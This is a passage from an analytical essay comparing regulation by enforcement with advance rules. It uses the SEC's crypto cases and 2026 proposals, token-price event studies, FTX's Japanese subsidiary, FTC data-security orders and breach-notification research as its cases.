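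Coinbase asked the SEC for rules in July 2022, and the SEC sued it eleven months later. In March 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the suit go ahead. As Stark stresses, she found that the disputed transactions "fall comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for decades. The January 2025 appeal ruling concerned Coinbase's petition for rules, and in a separate opinion Judge Stephanos Bibas complained that the SEC kept suing crypto companies for breaking the law but would not tell them how to comply.

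The two decisions are compatible. Failla was deciding whether existing law could apply to Coinbase, while the appeals court found only that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write new rules.

The SEC's leadership changed that same month. Between February and May 2025, the SEC dismissed seven crypto cases, including those against Coinbase, Binance and Payward, which owns the trading platform Kraken. The SEC's enforcement results for fiscal year 2025, reprinted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, list all seven. The SEC said its decision to drop the Coinbase case didn't reflect a view of the merits. The case ended more than seven years after the DAO report, before any appeals court had ruled on the SEC's theory.

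A challenge to a published rule moved much faster. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that widened the definition of a securities dealer. Two crypto trade groups sued in April, and a Texas judge struck the rule down in November.

### Guidance, proposals and statutes in late 2026

The SEC's main guidance is the interpretation it issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in March 2026. It classifies digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools and stablecoins as non-securities, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026). But an issuer can still sell these tokens through an investment contract, so the Howey test still applies. In the interpretation, the SEC also accepts that the test requires a common enterprise, although some of its earlier statements had suggested otherwise.

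Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* notes that the SEC has promised to follow the interpretation in enforcement, although some of its staff think Congress must settle the harder questions. A later Commission could replace the interpretation, as this Commission replaced staff guidance from 2019.

In August 2026 the SEC proposed a rule, Regulation Crypto Assets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026) describes its main terms. Without registering, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years, and a more established American issuer could raise up to $75 million a year. Both would have to disclose matters such as conflicts of interest, the security of their source code and who receives the tokens. Issuers using the larger exemption would also have to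 publish financial statements and regular reports.

Under another provision, the securities laws would stop applying to a token once its issuer had finished the work it promised buyers or had permanently abandoned that work. The issuer's reporting duties under those laws would end at the same time.

The SEC's proposed Regulation Crypto Assets runs to 401 pages and includes 154 questions for the public, which suggests how much work it takes to write a precise rule. Industry groups found the terms more generous than they had expected, according to Euronews' *SEC unveils new crypto rules hailed as win for digital asset industry* (2026). The comment period closed on October 20, as Paul Hastings' *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* reports. For now, firms are working from the March interpretation and staff answers to common questions. The SEC added three more answers on November 2, according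 to NewsBTC's *SEC Updates Crypto-Asset FAQs as Firms Seek Clarity on Federal Securities Rules* (2026).

Congress has passed one major crypto statute, the GENIUS Act of 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must fully back their tokens with reserves and report on those reserves every month. These duties take effect by January 2027.

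The broader CLARITY Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. It was still pending in mid-November 2026 (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it expires and its supporters will have to start again (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026).

### What happened to token prices

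Much of the quantitative research on SEC enforcement consists of event studies. *Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts* (Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, 2024) found that token prices fell by 12 percent in the week after the SEC specifically called them securities. *The Unintended Consequences of SEC Crypto Enforcement Actions*, also by Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, gives results for other periods. *Regulation by enforcement* (Brož, 2024) studied how major crypto assets reacted to SEC actions in general, and found a much smaller fall.

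| Study | Events | Assets | Period | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saggu and colleagues | SEC announcements from 2017 to 2023 that called a token a security | The named tokens | First 3 days | −5.2% |
| Saggu and colleagues | Same | Same | 1 week | −12% |
| Saggu and colleagues | Same | Same | 30 days | −17.2% |
| Brož | SEC enforcement actions from 2019 to 2023 | Major crypto assets | 3 days around the first news | −0.7% to −1.4% |

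The gap between 12 percent and about 1 percent is partly due to the length of the period. Over three days, named tokens fell by about four to seven times Brož's estimate, instead of nine to seventeen times.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of assets. American trading platforms may drop a token that the SEC calls a security. In June 2023, for example, the SEC named more than a dozen tokens in suits against Binance and Coinbase, and within days the brokerage Robinhood announced that it would drop three of them. Major assets that the SEC hasn't named, such as bitcoin, don't face this risk. Saggu and colleagues also find the largest losses among small, thinly traded tokens, which a study of major assets leaves out.

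The methods differ too. Saggu and colleagues say they compared each token's return with its own typical past return. Brož used a market model, which also adjusts for movements in the rest of the market. Suppose a token usually moves in line with the market and has no upward or downward trend. If it falls 12 percent in a week when the whole market falls 8 percent, the first method attributes all 12 points to the SEC and the second attributes only 4. But if the SEC's announcement caused the market's fall, the second method removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

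Brož also excluded events that coincided with other important news, and dated each case from the first press report of an investigation instead of the SEC's official announcement. Saggu and colleagues found unusual trading before the announcements they studied, which suggests that some traders knew about them in advance. If those traders had already pushed prices down, a study that starts at the official announcement misses part of the fall.

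The 12 percent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for a token that the SEC names, but it is weak evidence of how an average SEC action affects the crypto market.

*Digital Asset Innovations and Regulatory Fragmentation*, a draft paper by Guseva and Hutton (2022), compares the SEC with the CFTC, which also brings cases against crypto firms. It covers 116 enforcement events from April 2017 to November 2021. Prices reacted somewhat negatively to enforcement overall and much more negatively to SEC actions. Fraud cases didn't produce a similarly negative reaction.

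Guseva and Hutton think CFTC regulation may suit crypto better, but investors may have been reacting to the duty to register tokens, whichever agency enforced it. In ordinary token trading, the CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation but can't require tokens to be registered, so its cases rarely threaten a token's place on American platforms. The research also received money from the Ripple Impact Fund while the SEC was suing Ripple, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

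None of these studies measures investor protection. Suppose a token trades at $10 because its promoters secretly buy it from themselves. When the SEC exposes the scheme, the price falls by 60 percent, to $4. Current holders lose $6 per token, but everyone who would have bought at $10 is better off. An honest token could also fall by 60 percent if platforms dropped it for fear of the SEC, without protecting anyone. The two drops would look the same in an event study. Saggu and colleagues conclude that aggressive crackdowns fail to protect investors, but their price data can't establish that.

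### What firms changed

Fundraising data are more useful here because they show what issuers did. In *When the Means Undermine the Ends*, Guseva counted the forms that crypto issuers filed for private placements, which are lightly regulated sales of unregistered securities. Average filings more than tripled between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, just after the SEC's first crypto cases. Hardly any issuers chose the routes that require fuller disclosure. Guseva found one successful registration on the form she tracked for foreign issuers and four approved offerings under a lighter regime for small public sales.

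Enforcement thus seems to have pushed issuers to comply with the law in the cheapest way available, which gave investors less information than a registered offering would have. Whether investors knew less than before is less clear, because many earlier token sales had followed no disclosure rules. Token sales also boomed in early 2018 and then collapsed along with prices, so filings would probably have risen and fallen somewhat even without the SEC. By late 2019, filings were below their starting level.

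Several firms responded by withdrawing products. BlockFi stopped opening interest accounts, and Kraken paid $30 million in February 2023 and ended its American staking service, in which customers earned rewards for locking up tokens to help run a network. Kraken kept offering the service abroad. These withdrawals may have protected some people, such as Americans who wanted to open a BlockFi interest account in the summer of 2022 but couldn't, and so weren't caught in its bankruptcy. But withdrawing a product doesn't make it safer, and BlockFi's existing customers remained exposed.

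BlockFi's bankruptcy also shows how keeping customers' assets separate can protect them. BlockFi had kept nearly $300 million of crypto in separate wallets that paid no interest. In May 2023 the bankruptcy judge ruled that this crypto belonged to the wallet customers. Customers with interest accounts had to wait for repayment with the other creditors.

Binance is the clearest case in which an SEC suit improved the handling of customers' funds. In June 2023, the SEC alleged that Binance's founder controlled American customers' assets and had let companies he owned mix them with other money. Within two weeks, Binance and its American affiliate accepted a court order that kept those assets in the United States, under the control of the affiliate's own staff. The SEC obtained the order through its allegations about the handling of customers' money, and would have had much weaker grounds if it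 had complained only about missing registration.

In March 2022, SEC staff told public companies to record the crypto they held for customers as a liability and to explain the risks. Coinbase's next quarterly report warned that its customers might rank as ordinary unsecured creditors if it went bankrupt. The warning alarmed customers, and the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, promised to strengthen the legal protection in the terms for retail accounts and said the company should have done so earlier. The change presumably cost little, but Coinbase hadn't made it until it had to disclose the risk. The SEC withdrew the guidance in January 2025 after banks complained that it made holding crypto for customers too expensive.

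These examples fit the theory of uncertain standards, in which firms take extra care only if it improves their chances in court. Separating customers' assets perfectly was no defence to a charge of failing to register, although careful firms may have been less likely to attract an investigation. Fraud charges and orders about customers' assets do depend on how a firm behaved, so they give it a stronger reason to take care.

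Some firms avoided the duty by leaving the country. According to Dechert, the SEC now accepts that applying the old requirements to crypto pushed some issuers offshore and left American investors with fewer protections. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many firms left because of enforcement and how many for lower taxes or weaker rules. The SEC has a reason to emphasise the problem, since it is proposing a rule that would ease those requirements.

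### FTX's customers in Japan

Japan wrote its rules earlier than the United States, after disasters at two exchanges. The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, and from April 2017 Japan required crypto exchanges to register and to keep customers' assets separate from their own. In January 2018, thieves stole about $530 million of tokens from Coincheck. Since 2020, stricter rules have required exchanges to put customers' cash in trust and keep at least 95 percent of customers' crypto in offline wallets. Exchanges must match the rest with crypto of their own, and customers have first claim on these assets if the exchange fails.

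The bankruptcy of FTX, a large exchange based in the Bahamas, tested these rules in November 2022. Its managers had moved billions of dollars of customers' deposits to an affiliated trading firm. FTX's Japanese subsidiary was part of the same bankruptcy, but it still held its customers' assets, and Japan's financial regulator ordered it to keep them in the country. Customers in Japan could withdraw all their assets starting on February 21, 2023.

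Customers of the main international exchange waited until February 2025 for their first payments. The bankruptcy plan valued their crypto at its price on the day of the filing and paid smaller claims about 119 percent of that value. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and received about $20,000, enough to buy roughly a fifth of a bitcoin at the February 2025 price of about $95,000. Customers in Japan could withdraw their bitcoin itself two years earlier.

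| | Japanese subsidiary | Main international exchange |
|---|---|---|
| First access to funds | About 3 months after the bankruptcy | About 27 months |
| What a customer with one bitcoin received | One bitcoin | About $20,000 in cash |

The comparison is unusually informative because the same people owned both businesses and proved willing to take customers' money where they could. Customers' funds also stayed intact at LedgerX, a US derivatives business that FTX had bought, which was subject to CFTC rules on separating customers' property.

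Still, this is one bankruptcy, and FTX had bought the Japanese business only months before from a company that had held a Japanese registration for years, so FTX had little time to undermine the business's controls. The regulator's quick order may have mattered as much as the rule. The subsidiary's customers also had to wait three months because its systems depended on its parent's. Separation doesn't prevent theft either. In May 2024, hackers took about $300 million of bitcoin from another Japanese exchange, DMM Bitcoin, and its customers recovered their money because the parent group paid.

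Even with these limits, the Japanese case is better evidence of customer protection than any of the price studies. It supports a precise advance rule for a precaution that is easy to describe and an inspector can check. Lawmakers knew what to require because two exchanges had already failed, so the example is less helpful for dangers nobody has seen yet. The SEC's current proposal doesn't fill this gap, because it covers how issuers sell tokens and, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, leaves custody for later.

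### The dispute over regulation by enforcement

In an April 2026 statement reprinted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC's new leadership said that seven earlier registration cases against crypto firms were among those that identified no direct harm to investors and "produced no investor benefit or protection". It also called such cases a misreading of the securities laws and a waste of resources. The SEC didn't identify the seven, so they may or may not be the seven cases it dismissed in 2025.

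The objection that the cases involved no direct harm is weak, because a registration duty, like the rule on saw guards, applies before anyone gets hurt. The claim that the cases brought no benefit is more serious, and the evidence on private placements and abandoned products gives it some support. But if the dismissed case against Binance is one of the seven cases, the court order on customers' assets contradicts that claim.

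Stark, who worked in the SEC's enforcement division for over 18 years, thinks "regulation by enforcement" is just a hostile name for enforcing the law. He argues that securities law consists largely of broad principles and doesn't need to name every product, just as the law against theft doesn't need to mention lawnmowers. In the 1930s and 1940s, the same statutes covered sellers of whiskey warehouse receipts, oyster beds and live silver foxes. Stark also thinks crypto firms had ample notice from the DAO report, the Munchee order and the many cases that followed. He quotes a 2022 speech in which Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, suggested that firms had received the message but didn't like it.

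The lawnmower comparison works well for fraud, since anyone can avoid lying to investors without a special rule, but less well for registration. Short of closing, a platform can comply only if the SEC accepts an application that fits its business. Firms may have understood that the SEC wanted them to register and still not have known how.

Schiffrin (2026), in *The SEC is Supposed to Prevent Companies from Misleading Investors*, written for Better Markets, a nonprofit that argues for stricter financial regulation, defends the SEC's campaign against crypto firms. He points out that the campaign began under Jay Clayton, the chair during Donald Trump's first term, and that the SEC won almost all of its crypto cases. That record is a good answer to the charge that the agency misread the law, although Ripple won a partial victory and a high win rate partly reflects which cases an agency brings.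 It doesn't show that the cases made investors safer. On that point, Schiffrin argues that registration would have forced firms to disclose more, but few ever registered.

Both sides say they want the SEC to pursue fraud. The SEC's results for 2025 include charges against the founder of PGI Global over an alleged $198 million scheme. Issuers using the SEC's proposed exemptions would still be subject to the laws against fraud and manipulation (SEC, 2026). Schiffrin doubts the agency's commitment. In March 2026 the SEC settled with Justin Sun, whom it had accused of arranging hundreds of thousands of fraudulent trades to manipulate a token's price, on terms Schiffrin considers far too lenient. It then dropped other cases in which it had alleged fraud or manipulation.

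Some SEC cases combine charges of misleading the public with charges of failing to register. The SEC accused BlockFi of misleading customers as well as failing to register, and its suit against Binance included claims that the American affiliate had misled investors about its controls on manipulative trading. When the SEC dismissed the Binance case in May 2025, it dropped those claims along with the disputed registration claims.

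## FTC data-security orders and what they changed

In its data-security cases, the FTC faults companies for protecting their customers' data badly, whereas the SEC's registration cases are not about how careful a company was. The FTC's cases are therefore a better test of whether ex post enforcement makes firms spend more on safety.

### How a ban on unfair practices became a duty of care

The Federal Trade Commission Act doesn't mention computers, but the FTC applies the Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to data security. A company deceives its customers if its privacy policy promises strong security that the company doesn't provide. A company can avoid a deception charge by making no promises, but poor security is still unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers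 or competition.

*“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a DFRLab review from the Atlantic Council think tank, covers cases from 2002 to 2024 that involved a software flaw or a break-in and rested only on this ban. In 44 of the 47, the FTC accused the company of lacking "reasonable" security. It usually argued that experts had warned about the problem for years, that a fix was cheap or free, or that it had already accused another company of the same failure.

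Twenty of the complaints mention unencrypted stored data, and twelve mention poor training. Nine concern SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The FTC first cited this flaw in 2003 and was still citing it twenty years later. This doesn't prove other firms ignored the early cases, because the FTC picks out careless companies and the review has no figures for the rest.

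### What an order requires

The first consent order in DFRLab's set, against Microsoft in 2002, became the model for orders over the next sixteen years. Microsoft had to put an employee in charge of a written security programme, identify the risks to customers' information, adopt safeguards against them, and test and update those safeguards. The FTC left the choice of safeguards to the company.

The company must also hire an outside assessor, typically every two years for the life of the order. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that two recent proposed orders would last ten years instead of the usual twenty. One is against Illuminate Education, a school software company, and the other is against Illusory Systems, which runs a service for moving crypto between networks. Both require a senior executive to certify compliance every year.

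Illuminate's case shows what the FTC now considers unreasonable data security. In December 2021, a hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to reach the data of 10.1 million students. The FTC says a vendor had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses almost two years before. The company must now delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. Illusory lost more than $100 million of its customers' assets to a flaw in its code, and the FTC's proposed order requires it to have a way to pause the system quickly if something goes wrong.

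### Wyndham and the question of fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took the card details of more than 619,000 customers and that at least $10.6 million of fraud followed. At least one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros. The second break-in lasted about two months, and Wyndham discovered it only after customers complained about fraudulent charges.

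Wyndham fought the case, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies which precautions to take. It lost on both points in August 2015, in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (Ambro, 2015). Wyndham had insisted that courts, not the FTC, should interpret the statute. Judge Ambro, who later wrote the main Coinbase ruling, replied that the company was therefore entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not of the FTC's detailed views.

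Ambro held that the statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis much like Shavell's. Suppose that firewalls and monitoring would have cost Wyndham $1 million and that the break-ins did $10.6 million of harm. The precautions were then worth buying if they lowered the chance of that harm by at least about 9.4 percentage points. Wyndham would have had to estimate that chance in advance, and Ambro accepted that there would be borderline cases.

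In the Third Circuit's view, Wyndham knew, after its second break-in at the latest, that a court might fault its security (Inside Privacy, *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*). At least five earlier FTC complaints contained similar allegations. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

### LabMD and the order that was too vague

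A billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had the music-sharing program LimeWire on her computer. The program also shared her documents folder, which contained a file with the personal details of 9,300 patients. In 2008 a security firm called Tiversa found the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. Its administrative judge dismissed the case because nobody had shown that patients were likely to suffer substantial injury, but the commissioners overruled him. They ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, in much the same words as the Microsoft order.

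In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck the order down. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security was unfair, and considered how a judge would enforce the order. In the court's example, the FTC complains that LabMD's security programme lacks some measure. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme would include it, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order contains no standard for deciding which expert is right, so the judge can't punish LabMD for violating it.

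Many firms had spent years under orders with the same weakness. Each order was supposed to set a detailed rule for one company, but in practice it added a second vague standard to the one the company already had. The FTC could still punish obvious neglect or false statements, but it would have struggled in a close case.

Most companies accept an order instead of fighting, as the settlement models predict when a settlement costs little. Wyndham and LabMD fought, and their cases fit the models less well. An order wouldn't have threatened Wyndham's hotels, and LabMD had little business left to defend after it stopped testing in early 2014. LabMD could keep fighting partly because an advocacy group's lawyers represented it for free.

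### More specific orders since 2019

The FTC changed its data-security orders after the LabMD ruling. Of the fourteen later orders DFRLab counted, twelve require penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Six require multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from the user's phone. Companies must still assess their own risks and choose further safeguards, because no list written today will cover every threat for the next ten or twenty years.

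| | Orders on the old model | Orders since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Whatever is reasonable after a risk assessment | The same, plus named measures tied to the alleged failures |
| Outside assessor | Hired by the company; the FTC receives the first report and can ask for later ones | Still hired by the company, but the FTC approves the choice every two years and can see the working papers |
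| Executives | One employee coordinates the programme | A senior officer certifies compliance each year, and the board reviews the programme |

Some orders also bind executives personally. In 2023 the FTC required James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, to set up a security programme at any future company he runs or controls that collects data on more than 25,000 people. The requirement lasts ten years. A manager who expects to change jobs may care more about such an order than one that binds only his current employer.

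### No fine for a first violation

The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time its security is unfair or deceptive. It can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules on unfair practices, but it has no such rule for data security in general. It can also seek penalties from a company that breaks an existing order. In 2018 the maximum was $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation, so a company could pay about $15 million for one that lasted a year.

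Until 2021 the FTC also went directly to court to win consumers refunds, which are separate from fines. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, leaving a slower route that starts with an administrative case.

A company that has never been in trouble therefore faces little threat. Suppose an order costs a company $500,000 a year for twenty years, or $10 million in all, and the FTC pursues one careless company in a hundred. A careless company's expected loss is then only $100,000. The FTC brought roughly two of DFRLab's cases a year, so the actual chance may be lower than one in a hundred.

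If careless firms do fear a first breach, the FTC is probably not the main reason. Other authorities and private plaintiffs also pursue firms after breaches. Illuminate agreed in 2025 to pay three states $5.1 million. The credit bureau Equifax agreed after its 2017 breach to pay $275 million in civil penalties, all to states and a federal agency other than the FTC, and at least $300 million towards a fund for consumers.

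### Whether orders improve security

Twitter spent more than a decade under an FTC data-security order. In January 2009 an intruder guessed an administrative password, a common dictionary word in lower case, and fake messages soon appeared from accounts including Barack Obama's. The order took effect in March 2011 and required outside assessments every two years for ten years.

In July 2020, with the order still in force, a group that included a Florida teenager phoned Twitter employees and tricked them into giving up their login details. The group took over dozens of prominent accounts, including Obama's again, and used them to collect about $118,000 in bitcoin. New York's financial regulator found that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for about seven months. Later that year the company hired a well-known hacker, Peiter Zatko, to lead security, so the attack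 may have changed its priorities more than the order did.

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty for violating the 2011 order. The penalty was for using phone numbers and email addresses to target advertising after telling users it wanted them for security, not for the hack. That summer Zatko, whom Twitter had fired, alleged that the company had never complied with the order. Twitter disputed his account. If he was right, years of outside assessments had failed to make the company comply.

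The FTC has more directly punished weak security at a company already under an order. LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, accepted an order in 2010. In 2015 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges that included failing to maintain the security programme the order required. One commissioner dissented, partly because outside assessors had certified that LifeLock met the payment card industry's security standard.

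Like the factories in Gujarat, companies under these orders choose and pay the people who check them. In 2017, Facebook's assessor reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively over a two-year period in which Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data. The FTC can now reject assessors and read their papers, which addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't assign assessors at random or pay them from a common pool, as the Gujarat experiment did.

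Orders also arrive late, often after the company has fixed the original problem.

| Company | Security failure | FTC complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | January to April 2009 | June 2010 | Order in March 2011 |
| Wyndham | April 2008 to late 2009 | June 2012 | Settlement in December 2015 |
| LabMD | July 2007 to May 2008 | August 2013 | Order struck down in June 2018 |
| Illuminate | December 2021 to January 2022 | December 2025 | Order in June 2026 |

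Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025) dates the FTC's proposed order against Illuminate to December 1, 2025, and EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports the final version in June 2026. The FTC's complaint alleges that Illuminate stored students' data unencrypted only until January 2022, the month the break-in ended, so the company seems to have fixed that failure almost four years before the FTC proposed an order. The order can still add pressure to keep up the effort after the shock of the breach wears off.

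No published study appears to have measured whether firms under FTC orders spend more on security or suffer fewer breaches than similar firms without them. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether orders issued since 2019 work better than earlier ones, or whether an order makes a company's competitors more careful. DFRLab analysed only what the FTC wrote, so its work doesn't show how companies responded.

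Simply comparing breaches before and after an order would be misleading. Suppose 100 companies each have a 10 percent chance of a breach every year, and the FTC puts the ten that suffer one under orders. Even if the orders do nothing, only about one of those ten will have a breach the next year, a 90 percent drop. A useful study would compare these firms with others that had similar breaches but were not put under orders, but there are few cases to work with.

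### The Safeguards Rule

Some financial companies have been subject to an ex ante rule since 2003. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers lenders outside the banking system, tax preparers, car dealers that arrange loans, and similar firms. Much like the old consent orders, the original version required a risk assessment and "appropriate" safeguards. In 2021 the FTC amended the rule to require encryption, multifactor authentication and either continuous monitoring or regular tests, and most of the amendments took effect in June 2023. Since May 2024, firms have also had to notify the FTC of any breach affecting 500 or more customers within 30 days of discovering it.

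Few estimates exist of what such duties cost. The car dealers' trade association told the FTC that the amended rule would cost an average dealership about $294,000 at the start and $277,000 a year after that. The association opposed the amendments, so its figures are probably high, but even a tenth of those amounts would be a larger and more certain expense than the prospect of an FTC case under the general ban.

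The statute behind the Safeguards Rule did not give the FTC power to seek civil penalties for a first violation. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended adding that power. The rule is clearer than the general ban about what firms must do, but it gives the FTC little more power to punish firms that don't comply.

Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the amended duties, including the written risk assessment and the penetration tests. Researchers could compare firms just above and below that threshold, as Johnson did with OSHA's press releases, but no one seems to have published such a study.

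### Breach-notification laws

In 2002, California passed the first broad law requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and every other state had followed by 2018. These laws work here as ex ante disclosure rules because they set the duty in advance and require companies to notify customers whether or not anyone misuses their data. Some scholars class them as ex post because the duty starts with a breach.

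Legislators hoped that the embarrassment of disclosing a breach would make firms invest in security. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested this with an unusually direct measure, which was how up to date the server software of 213,810 American companies was. A server's reply to a browser often includes its software version, and the Internet Archive had saved these replies for years.

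To test California's law, he compared Californian firms with firms elsewhere. He used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, because the law also covered out-of-state companies with Californian customers. The law led Californian firms to run software about 2 percent newer, a difference of roughly ten days, or about a month for the busiest websites.

Newer software was associated with fewer successful attacks. For a busy health-care website in 2017, the predicted chance of a hack in a year was about 1.0 percent with month-old software and 1.4 percent with year-old software. Even if the software's age caused the whole difference, using software ten days newer would lower the chance by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The law may have affected other precautions more, since companies can also neglect security outside their web servers.

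Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, in *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, tracked more than 150,000 organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57 percent used server software with severe known flaws when secure versions were available. The same data could help researchers test whether companies under an FTC order updated their servers faster than similar companies did after a breach.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti studied harm to consumers instead and found, as Murciano-Goroff reports, that notification laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent. This is a benefit of disclosure, but it doesn't show that firms invested more in safety, because customers who learn of a breach can protect themselves by canceling a card or watching an account more closely.

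Studies disagree on whether breach-notification laws reduce breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compares firms as states adopted the laws at different times, and finds significantly fewer breaches afterwards. Firms under the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with technology expertise and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. Other researchers who used the same staggered timing found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Both findings rely on breach counts from public records, which the laws also change by forcing firms to report more breaches.

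Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, question whether customers punish companies for data breaches. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. Hydari and colleagues compared 188 of its stores that had a Lowe's, its main rival, within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers switched to Lowe's because of the breach, the first group should have lost sales relative to the second. Neither sales nor visits showed a clear drop in the eleven weeks after the disclosure.

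The result is weaker than the title suggests. The margin of error on sales is wide enough to include a loss of more than 10 percent, although the estimate for visits makes a drop of much more than 5 percent unlikely. Sales also don't reflect Home Depot's expenses from the breach, which were about $298 million before insurance, including legal settlements, or under half a percent of one year's revenue. Disclosure helped the people who sued Home Depot find out what had happened.

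Some firms may prepare to pay for breaches instead of preventing them. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, companies held more cash after their states passed breach notification laws. This suggests they took the risk seriously, but holding more cash doesn't prevent breaches.

### Spending by hospitals before and after a breach

Notification laws had a clearer effect where they named a precaution. Many of these laws exempt a company from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals adopted more encryption in states with such exemptions. But encryption didn't reduce the number of data losses that hospitals made public, and losses involving fraud or missing equipment became more common. Miller and Tucker suspected that staff had grown less careful. A rule can raise spending on the precaution it rewards without improving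 security overall.

Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before any breach had fewer failures later than those that invested in response to one, and got more security for their money. This supports getting firms to invest early, which advance rules are meant to do.

Kwon and Johnson also found that early investment did less good when it came with outside pressure, such as regulation. Hospitals that invest voluntarily may choose measures that address their own weaknesses, while those under pressure buy whatever satisfies the rule. But hospitals that invest early and voluntarily are probably better managed in other ways too, and investment wasn't randomly assigned. The study therefore gives some support for imposing duties in advance and some reason to let firms choose the measures,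 which is roughly how the FTC's newer orders work.

### Lawyers and breach reports

After a breach, a company needs to find out how the attackers got in. A written report helps its engineers prevent the next attack, but customers who sue may demand a copy. American law protects confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. It generally doesn't protect reports the company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons.

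In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to give its report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a similar report, noting that it contained pages of advice on tightening the firm's security. A report was therefore harder to keep secret if the company had used it to improve its security.

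Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to make recommendations, restrict who in the company sees the findings, and increasingly ask them not to write a report. As a result, some engineers must repair a network without a full account of how it failed, and insurers lose information that could help them tell other clients which precautions work.

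Models of avoiding knowledge predict this behaviour, although here firms investigate the breach and then avoid writing down the results. The interviews can't show how often this leads to another breach. They also describe the effect of lawsuits in general, and firms probably worry more about private plaintiffs than about the FTC. But the FTC's cases create the same incentive. Its complaint against Illuminate relies partly on the vendor's early warning, and a company that had never commissioned a review would have left no such evidence.

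Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would give breach reports stronger protection in court but require companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. In the battery example, the company tests its product if the report stays secret, which suggests why their proposal could work. The FTC's newer orders instead stop a company from using certain legal privileges to withhold its assessor's documents from the agency.

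### Uber's concealed breach

Uber hid a breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating an earlier one. In 2014, an intruder accessed drivers' data using a key that an Uber engineer had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In November 2016, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC about the company's security. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had again used credentials from GitHub, this time to take the data of 57 million riders and drivers.

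Uber paid the hackers behind its second breach $100,000 in bitcoin through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In August 2017 the FTC announced a settlement with Uber without knowing about this breach. A new chief executive disclosed it that November, and the FTC replaced the settlement with a stricter one, which required Uber to report certain future incidents.

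Uber's managers had reason to think that disclosing the breach would be expensive, because the breach repeated the failure under investigation. Their silence fits the models of self-reporting. State laws already required Uber to notify drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken, but it didn't do that either. A clear duty set in advance also failed to produce disclosure, because the managers expected to keep the breach secret.

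The FTC's final order against Uber included no fine, though the company paid the states $148 million in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The conviction gives security chiefs at other firms a personal reason not to hide a breach from investigators, and it may also give them another reason to let lawyers handle the paperwork.

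### Whether settlements can serve as precedent

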